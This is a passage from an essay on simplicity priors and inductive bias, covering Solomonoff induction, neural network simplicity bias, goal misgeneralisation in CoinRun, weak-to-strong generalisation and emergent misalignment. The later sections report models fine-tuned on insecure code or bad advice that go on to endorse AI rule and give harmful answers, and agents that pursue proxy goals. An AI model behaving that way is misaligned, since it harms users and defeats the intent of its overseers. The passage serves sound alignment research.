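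These results don't apply to the engineers' learner, because it can't avoid the photographs they show it. For pure prediction, the invariance theorem still limits the harm a bad reference machine can do. A learner that requested its own photographs would have less protection. If its prior made it nearly certain that requesting a photograph of a forced smile would lead to disaster, it would never request one, and might never learn that people can smile without being happy. Forcing the learner to explore would help, but Leike and Hutter point out that it would then have to take some actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

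### Complexity without a vocabulary

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues that differences in complexity come entirely from the interpreter between a rule and the world. He calls this interpreter an abstraction layer and describes it by its vocabulary, which is the set of basic facts it can express directly. A rule combines some of these facts, and its complexity is the number of facts in the shortest equivalent combination.

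In a world with only four possible states, we can represent a fact by the set of states in which it is true, which gives 15 sets if we leave out the empty one. If the vocabulary has a term for each set, every consistent rule takes one term, so no rule is simpler than another. Rules differ in simplicity only when the vocabulary lacks some of these terms.

In practice, shorter rules often generalise better. Bennett's explanation is that engineers design vocabularies to be useful and natural selection favours adaptable organisms, so the most versatile rules tend to have short forms. He argues that a rule generalises well because it is "weak", meaning compatible with many of the statements the vocabulary allows. In his earlier experiments, choosing weak rules instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%.

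The argument about the full vocabulary is convincing, but weakness doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a language. We measure weakness by counting statements in a particular vocabulary, so changing the vocabulary can change how two rules rank. The proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes every task is equally likely, which the engineers have no reason to believe about photographs of people.

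### Short programs or few programs

A standard theorem in learning theory seems to give separate support to Occam's razor. Suppose the engineers write down a list of N rules before they see any photographs, then collect n photographs at random. A rule that is wrong about a fraction e of all photographs has a chance of at most (1 − e)^n of fitting the whole collection. The chance that any rule this bad fits is at most N times larger. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list that fits all n labels has

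error rate on new photographs ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

There seems to be a mathematical reason to trust short programs. About 2.1 million programs are 20 bits or shorter. If one of them fits 5,000 labels, the engineers can be 99% confident that it will be wrong about fewer than 0.4% of new photographs.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that the theorem doesn't depend on shortness, because its formula includes the number of rules on the list but not their length. If the engineers had picked 2.1 million programs of a million bits each by lottery, and one of them had fitted every label, they would have had the same guarantee. Short programs do well by this standard because there are few of them, and any equally small list does as well if the engineers fix it in advance.

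Defenders can answer that a lottery would almost certainly produce no rule that fits, whereas short programs fit real data surprisingly often. This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on experience of the world rather than on the theorem. It also doesn't help us choose between happiness and smiles. If both rules are on the list and fit every label, the guarantee applies to both, because it covers only new photographs drawn in the same way as the old ones.

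### The search for a natural machine

Most defenders accept that some universal machines are absurd and try to exclude them. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They admit that no such agreement exists and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. They also describe assembly language, a processor's basic instructions, as fairly unbiased. A long string built into an invented language would reappear in full when the program was translated into assembly.

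Suppose everyone agreed on machine A as the reference, and counted another machine as natural only if the interpreters between it and A took at most 1,000 bits in each direction. The lead of one concept over another could then change by at most 2,000 bits between A and any other natural machine. The smile detector leads "happy person" by 48,000 bits on A, so it would lead by at least 46,000 on all of them. Machine B would not qualify, since its interpreter on A takes 49,980 bits. This answers the sceptics if we accept the reference machine.

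The agreement between natural machines is less useful for rules of similar length. Suppose "a smile that reaches the eyes" takes 2,900 bits on A and "any smile" takes 2,000. The 900-bit gap is too small for the agreement to settle, so different natural machines could rank the two rules in opposite orders. Even a 1,000-bit interpreter, which is a short program, can change the odds by a factor of 2^1,000. At the 1% error rate used earlier, offsetting that change would take about 151 photographs on which the rules disagree.

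Which machines count as natural also depends on the choice of reference machine. If the agreed reference were B, and a machine needed only a short interpreter on it to count as natural, A would qualify, because its interpreter on B is one bit long. Both machines would then be natural, even though the concept that is simpler on one is not the simpler one on the other. A real learner that has B's library will behave like B whether or not theorists call B natural.

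Short interpreters don't guarantee sensible behaviour either. Leike and Hutter calculated interpreter lengths for their own bad machines. With a reward threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run any program for the ordinary machine with at most seven extra bits. An interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of the plan, which is short for a plan like "do nothing". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists another machine as unnatural, although ordinary programs need no extra bits to run on it.

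The test does exclude some bad machines. Leike and Hutter built one for an agent with a fixed lifetime. It puts one random bit in front of every program for each step of that lifetime and uses these bits to scramble the agent's actions, so that every action looks equally good. For a lifetime of a million steps, this adds a million bits to every ordinary program, so a limit on interpreter length would rule out the machine.

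Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines without first choosing a reference machine. As Leike and Hutter describe it, his method has machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters making a simulation more likely. A stationary distribution of this process, meaning a set of probabilities that further simulation would leave unchanged, could have measured how natural each machine is, but none exists.

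### Putting prior knowledge into the machine

Solomonoff came to see the dependence on a machine as useful, because choosing the machine lets people build in what they already know. On this view, it is legitimate to choose machine B. Someone who wants a program to learn about human happiness, and who already knows a good deal about people, should choose a machine that gives human concepts short descriptions.

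Rathmanner and Hutter suggest including the knowledge without changing the machine, by putting it before the new observations and asking the learner to continue the combined sequence. If this prefix contained all of science, they expect that the choice of machine would make little difference to most predictions, because the sequence would be so long.

If the prefix were a huge collection of human writing, the smile detector would lose its large advantage on machine A, as it does with a pretrained language model. A difference of perhaps 60 bits might remain, and which rule it favours could still depend on the machine. Both rules fit the engineers' original photographs, so even this small difference would decide which one the learner prefers.

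This is a better answer than looking for a natural machine, because it describes something developers can do. But accepting it means accepting most of what the sceptics claim. Defenders wanted a universal measure of simplicity, whereas here simplicity depends on what the learner knows, and if we don't know that, we can't tell which concept it will find simpler. The prefix also doesn't rule out the labeller model, because human writing makes that model easier to describe too.

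### What "simple" means for a neural network

Carlsmith's 2023 essay on simplicity and scheming separates several ideas that people conflate when they say that training favours simple algorithms. One is re-writing simplicity, which is measured by the length of the code needed to write out what a network does in some programming language. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and has the same problem, that the length depends on the language chosen. Another is parameter simplicity, which is measured by the number of parameters the network uses to run the algorithm. People sometimes call an algorithm simple merely because training is likely to produce it. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, because it makes the claim that training favours simple algorithms true by definition.

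Carlsmith is unsure when the constants between languages are small enough to ignore. They are clearly too large to ignore for machines A and B, where the interpreter is almost as long as the program for "happy person".

Parameter simplicity partly avoids this difficulty, because the design of the network takes the place of a description language. It also suggests why training might favour simplicity, since a rule that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other tasks. But a rule that is short in Python may take up a large part of a network, and vice versa. Which of two concepts is simpler might also differ between networks, or change within one network as it learns more about people. Researchers have to train a network on examples that fit both concepts, then test it on cases where the two differ, to find out which one it favours.

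## What neural networks trained from scratch treat as simple

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how its units respond to one another. Developers usually start with random parameters, and training then changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Most networks in common use have a simplicity bias, although a network need not have one, because nobody writes out a list of rules and gives the short ones more weight. Researchers can measure part of this bias before training starts.

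### A prior made of random networks

Suppose you choose a network's parameters at random and write down its answer to every possible input. The complete set of answers is a function. New random parameters usually give a different function, but some functions come up far more often than others. The network's prior is

P(f) = the chance that random parameters make the network compute the function f

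This resembles writing a program for a universal machine by flipping coins. Random parameters replace the coin flips, and the network's architecture (the arrangement of its units and the operations they perform) replaces the machine.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this prior on a very small task in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), published in final form in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each input was seven yes-or-no values, and the output was a single yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such strings, about 3 × 10^38. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of these functions. The researchers drew random parameters 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared.

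Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, they used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a method that looks for stretches of a string that have occurred before. A string of 128 zeros compresses to very little, while an irregular string hardly compresses at all. If C(f) is the complexity of a function by this measure, they found that, roughly,

P(f) is proportional to 2^(−C(f))

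Each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, as in Solomonoff's prior, but the bits measure compressed length instead of program length.

How fast a function's probability falls with its complexity matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity C grows as about 2^C. If each has a probability of about 2^(−C), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8C), functions with a complexity of 100 would have a total probability about a thousand (2^10) times that of functions with a complexity of 50. A learner with that prior would mostly find complex functions that fit its training data and fail on new data.

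Mingard and colleagues tested whether the prior affects learning by increasing the spread of the random starting parameters eightfold, which weakened the simplicity bias. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the huge number of complex ones. They then trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until every label was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 labels, and one picked at random from these does no better than chance on the rest. The network with the stronger bias made significantly fewer mistakes when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

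With the stronger bias, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas the weaker bias typically led to functions more complex than the target. So in this task, an ordinary network with too little data tended to learn a rule that was too simple, as the argument about proxies predicts.

This prior describes networks before training, and training could in principle override it. Mingard and colleagues found that it mostly didn't, because training reached functions of each complexity about as often as drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit the data would. They saw similar patterns with small networks on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), though they couldn't do the full calculation at that scale. They add that training probably contributes useful biases of its own, which probably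 account for much of the recent progress in large language models.

Recent work broadly supports the first half of this account. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a strong skew towards simple functions in networks with random weights as a recurring theme of the research. The second half is less settled. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mainly examines whether any of the initial bias remains visible after training.

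### The architecture determines what is simple

The experiment with the starting parameters worked only because Mingard and colleagues used tanh as the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When they used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, changing the spread of the parameters hardly affected the prior.

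Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied such choices systematically in *Neural Redshift*. They gave many kinds of network random parameters and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways: how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes, how high an order of polynomial is needed to describe the function, and how well the function compresses. The three measures agreed closely. Networks with ReLU activations produced simple functions by all three measures, however many layers they had and however large their parameters were. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the researchers added layers or enlarged the parameters.

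Among the other components, connections that let a signal skip a layer made the functions simpler, while multiplying signals together, as a transformer's attention layers do, made them more complex. The number of units in each layer made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it could be trained to fit data but was practically useless for predicting anything new. An untrained copy of GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly compressible sequences of text, and changing the activation function also made these more or less complex.

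Designers therefore put the simplicity bias into networks, mostly without meaning to. They kept the components that worked on the tasks they tried, many of which were image tasks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a computer search for the best activation function for each of more than twenty datasets. For image classification, the search starting from ReLU found a function very close to one already in wide use. For tabular data, regression and modular arithmetic, it found functions that favoured more complex rules and performed better than ReLU. On one arithmetic task, the new function made learning about ten times faster.

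### Short programs that networks find hard

The result about compressed length does not show that networks favour short programs, because Lempel-Ziv compression detects only repetition. A short program can print the digits of π, but they contain no repetition that the method could use, so by this measure they are about as complex as random digits. In discussing the experiment, Sterkenburg makes the more general point that any predictor that can be run corresponds to some computable measure of description length. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so even if it were an objective measure of simplicity, a network's bias would be towards something else.

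A test in *Neural Redshift* shows that a network can generalise well on one task and poorly on another whose program is almost exactly as long. The network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to predict whether dividing their sum by M leaves a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. The researchers tried M = 10, M = 7 and M = 4, and the programs for these versions differ only in that one number. The ReLU network could fit the training labels in every version, but it did well on new lists only when M was 10. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer flips as the sum increases, and ReLU networks have a bias against functions that flip often. After tuning, some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions.

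Parity is another example. The program "count the ones and say whether the total is odd" is very short, but it has long been hard for networks to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work that traces the difficulty to the lack of partial clues. If the answer depends on the parity of six inputs, knowing five tells you nothing about the answer, so training can't build up the rule in stages. The same review cites a 2026 finding that the simplicity bias of transformers is so extreme that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn.

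Some theoretical work supports a closer link with program length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's parameters as small as possible, a common aim in training, is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. But a result about the smallest parameters that could do a job doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In the arithmetic test, training found a rule that fit the examples but did not find a short program that would also have fit new ones.

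This changes premise 3 of the original argument, which concerns the learner's starting odds. A network's starting odds do strongly favour some rules over others, but the description language behind them is set by the network's architecture. The smile detector may still be simpler than "happy person" for a network, but its shorter program on machine A doesn't show that it is.

### Easy features against better ones

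In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which several features predicted the label and one was clearly the simplest. They defined a feature's simplicity by the boundary a learner must draw to use it. A learner needs one cut-off if all the positive examples have high values and all the negative ones have low values, and six if the positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands.

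The networks used only the simplest feature. In one test, the data contained 249 complex features that each predicted every label perfectly, alongside one simple feature. Scrambling all 249 did not affect the network's accuracy, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The networks could learn the complex features, and did so perfectly when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

A test with pictures gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. In one class the digit was 0 and the vehicle was a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the vehicle was a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify by the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles did not change their answers, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

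This is the engineers' problem again, because the training labels gave no reason to choose one feature over the other. In a more surprising experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a learner relying on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The complex features, with seven bands each, still predicted the labels perfectly. The networks kept using the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right, even after an extensive search for better training settings.

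A learner that minimised the two-part code would not have done this. Guessing a tenth of the labels adds one bit for every ten examples. A rule with six cut-offs instead of one might take 50 extra bits, at ten bits per cut-off, so its total would be shorter after about 500 examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts that learners switch in this way from simple shortcuts to complex features once there is enough data to justify the longer description. The networks of 2020 didn't switch. They got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training labels right, which looks like the smile detector with its list of exceptions. These networks favoured the easy feature more strongly than a preference for short descriptions would explain.

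These datasets were artificial, designed so that one feature was much simpler than the rest. Later work has shown that the feature a network relies on depends on its architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, networks had to predict a number from an image that combined a handwritten digit with a band of colour. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. As Teney and colleagues raised the complexity that the networks were biased towards, reliance on the digit rose to a peak and then fell.

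The 2025 search for activation functions included a similar test with ten classes, in which each image combined a digit and a photograph. A ReLU network used only the digit, so when only the photograph was informative, it was right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. With an activation function chosen for the purpose, the network relied more on the photograph, but it drifted back to the digit with enough further training. To find that function, Teney and colleagues needed images in which only the photograph, the harder feature, predicted the label. The engineers could do the same for happiness and smiles if they had photographs that separated the two, but then they could simply add those photographs to the training set.

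### Texture and shape

For several years, the best-known evidence about what image networks learn easily came from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The study tested convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, after training them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a widely used network.

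The training data explained much of the difference. Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet by repainting each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same architecture, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network limited to patches nine pixels wide. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for 10% of the repainted ones. Tiny patches of texture are enough to narrow the label to five guesses in most ordinary photographs, so a network can do well on them without learning the shape of a whole cat.

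In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute even the original finding. They point out that the mixed pictures had texture across the background as well as on the object, which favoured texture in networks that add up evidence from the whole image. The human participants also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small details of shape. After the same shuffling, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62%.

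The comparison isn't entirely even, because by Burgert and colleagues' own measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in place, while the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. But more importantly, the two papers agree that older networks depended heavily on small local details, whether we call them texture or shape, and that changing the training made them depend on these much less. The kind of image mattered too, as networks for medical scans relied more on colour and those for satellite pictures relied more on texture. Which features a network learns easily therefore depends on both its architecture and its data.

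### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied networks that act, whereas the networks discussed so far only classified things or predicted numbers. Their main example was CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent, a network that controls the character, earned a reward only for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

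The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in every training level, just as "happy person" and "smiling face" fit all the engineers' labels. This explains why the agent could end up with the wrong goal, but explaining why agents trained from different random starting points consistently did so requires an inductive bias.

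It is harder to say whether that bias is towards simplicity. Langosco and colleagues write that going right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn", but they didn't measure the simplicity of the two goals separately from the result. Without such a measure, saying that the agent learned the simpler goal comes close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. It is plausible that going right is simpler, because it doesn't require the agent to recognise anything. Another of their experiments also fits the pattern of easy visual features. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

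A rival explanation is that some goals give the agent more frequent guidance. In CoinRun, an agent has to keep moving right from the start of a level whichever goal it has, while the coin matters only at the end. In a related game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including many it could never use. "Collect keys" is not obviously a simpler goal than "open chests", but when keys are scarce, the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, because it needs a key first, and each key it collects is progress towards opening a chest.

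The CoinRun agent also counts against a single scale of simplicity, because two parts of it, trained on the same levels, learned different proxies. One part, the actor, chose the agent's moves, and the other, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been following the critic, the character would have stopped beside the wall, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far.

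Fairly small changes to the training levels were enough to correct the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of them, the agent went for it far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The proxy's advantage was evidently small in this game, where a coin is about as easy to see as a wall. It might be much larger for a concept like happiness, which no network can detect from a few pixels.

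Both remedies require someone to know that the coin's position is the problem. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) needed less help. It trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the end, and then continued to learn, without reward, on levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that it generalised to the right goal. The developers still had to supply levels that distinguished the coin from the end of the level, but they didn't have to label them.

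## What pretrained language models learn when two rules fit the data

The CoinRun agent had to learn what a coin or a wall looks like during the same training that gave it a goal. A pretrained language model has probably acquired concepts such as "true", "helpful" and "harmful" before developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). If those examples fit both the intended concept and a proxy, the model may need only a small change to learn either. Several groups of researchers have tested which one models learn in such cases.

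### A strong student and a weak teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the labeller model. The researchers wanted to know how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small language model in place of the people. They first trained this model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student could learn to do the task or to predict the teacher's labels, but only the second rule fits every label, because it also reproduces the teacher's errors.

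They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the student made up:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

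The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were similar in size |
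| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students were more accurate than their teachers in nearly every setting, so they had not simply learned to reproduce their teachers' labels. But they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

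Longer training led to more copying. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its score on the chatbot task often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Similarly, in the earlier calculation with the engineers' wrong labels, the intended concept can lead for a while before the labeller model overtakes it. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should copy its teacher perfectly.

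The student copied the teacher less when it was also rewarded for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher's. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers better than it matched the labels it had trained on. The method made little difference on some tasks and lowered the score on others.

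These results favour the view that pretraining makes the intended concept easy to select, but the test may have been too easy. The text used to pretrain a large language model contains a great deal about what people think and say, but hardly anything about how a particular small language model gets sentiment wrong. The large model therefore probably had no stored concept of "what the teacher would say", though it may well have one of "what the rater would say". Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also warn that the pretraining text contained many examples of people doing such tasks well, which may not be true of tasks that no person can do.

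### When the student shares the teacher's mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 of the language tasks. Teachers scored 79.2% on average and students 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong but the large model got right after training on correct labels. Some of these correct answers are luck, because each question has two possible answers, but a student that copied the teacher exactly would have got none of them right.

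Students gained less on tasks where they and their teachers tended to make the same mistakes, probably because a student that shares a mistake has no better answer of its own. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They were concerned about AI systems that supervise other AI systems, but the same problem could arise with human labellers, since a model trained on human writing may have learned many of our errors.

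Some explanations of the students' success don't involve stored concepts. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier theory: the student has greater capacity than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a related theory in which the student does better because it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. A practical consequence, according to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), is that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because an error does no harm if the student can't learn it.

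Early stopping must be part of the explanation, because the scores fell with further training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory that the student should not be trained too much on weak labels. But early stopping doesn't explain why the student learns the right answers before it learns the teacher's errors. The most obvious reason is what the student learned in pretraining, which would also explain why larger students copied the teacher less.

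Language models can learn a labeller's mistakes when the data identifies the labeller. The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* learned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that the probes that recovered the truth from these models were trained only on questions without Bob. The models' own training data included both kinds of answer, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from Bob's answers alone.

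The largest recent improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a student model with four billion parameters from a teacher with half a billion. The task, which had given the worst results in 2023, was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap within five days, whereas two of the researchers had recovered at most 23% after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods.

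One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, shows that the labels may have to contribute very little. Without using any labels, it searched the student's internal states for a pattern that seemed to separate better answers from worse ones. It used the teacher's labels to decide which end of the pattern meant "better", a choice that takes one bit. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the pattern and the teacher agreed.

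The agents could check their predictions against the correct labels as often as they liked, so developers couldn't simply copy this success where nobody knows the right answers. The agents' methods also didn't always transfer. One of their best ideas also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They found that the model's own preferences between answers had been too weak to correct the labels, though they suspected that asking for them in a better way might have helped.

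### Insecure code and bad character

In the teacher experiments, the model's stored concepts mostly helped the researchers. They had the opposite effect in a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Betley's group fine-tuned safety-trained chatbots on answers containing insecure code. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) mentions endorsements of rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny.

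The training examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user". Betley's group also tried secure code, and insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, but neither had the same effect. The second comparison is especially informative because the code was still insecure, but the answer would no longer harm the person who asked for it.

Other researchers have since obtained the same result with bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice respectively. Each model answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The bad behaviour had clearly spread, but the models still behaved acceptably about 70% of the time, so "harm the user"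 does not describe them accurately.

### Why the broad rule may be cheaper

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions on two measures, efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the model's parameters, and stability is how well it survives small disturbances to those parameters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to reach by these measures.

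A narrower fault can need a larger change, because a model that already has a concept of bad advice can select the whole concept more easily than part of it. Suppose again that the model has a million stored features, each with a 20-bit address. "Give bad advice" takes one address, or 20 bits. "Give bad advice, but only about medicine" takes a second address for the condition, or 40 bits in total. If every training question is about medicine, both rules fit, and a simplicity prior favours the broad one by about a million to one.

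A change in parameters is not a program length, so these bits are only an analogy. The change is closer to what Carlsmith calls parameter simplicity. Still, the comparison supports the claim that a broad human notion can be the simpler rule for a pretrained model, even when a narrower rule fits all the training data. This would help the engineers if "happy person" were the broad notion and "smiling person in a studio photograph" the narrow one, but it would hurt them if a fault in their examples happened to fit some other broad notion.

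*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from earlier work that has the same structure but no harmful content. Models trained on outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century. Both "use the old names for birds" and "it is the nineteenth century" fit the data, and a model trained on human text can also be expected to have the second idea already.

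### Other explanations of the spread

The spread might be an accident of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a training run that would fit the bad examples equally well without the broad misbehaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules for how the size of each adjustment changed over time, and none produced such a run. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the schedules all used the same basic method, model and data, so a very different optimiser might still find the narrow solution.

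*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away some of the safety training that held back behaviour the model had learned from its pretraining text. On this account, the model doesn't select a concept of harm. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets led to some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers led to more. It is hard to see what concept of harm a model could learn from the most upvoted answers.

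Erosion of the safety training can't be the whole explanation, because training on Betley's secure code should have eroded it too. If the models were just returning to their pretrained behaviour, we would also expect them to misbehave on the same questions as the original pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues compared their harmlessness scores on 1,414 ordinary questions and found an average correlation of only about 0.30.

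The most detailed alternative comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the misbehaviour spreads from the training examples to whatever the model represents as similar, as other learned behaviour does. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the training prompts in the model's internal representation. Afterwards, they scored how evil the model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, so prompts further from the training prompts tended to get less evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was −0.07.

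That correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer where it was strongest. Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single concept of evil. When they rewrote the same content as coding tasks instead of requests for advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the internal changes that different datasets produced in one model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse.

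Askin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by separating the subject of a question from the task. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained a model on harmful answers for one combination at a time. Bad behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A model that had learned to be a bad medical tutor was more likely to be a bad finance tutor than to write a bad medical summary.

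They then tried to reproduce the spread without any human concepts. They trained a small network from scratch on sequences of invented symbols, in which every task had two acceptable kinds of answer. They taught it to give the first kind everywhere, then to give the second kind for one task and subject. The change spread to other tasks and subjects, even though neither kind of answer was harmful. It spread further for tasks the network had learned well. For a difficult task, it also spread further when the pretraining data contained more answers of the second kind. How common a behaviour is in pretraining can therefore affect how far it spreads, whether or not it corresponds to a simple human idea.

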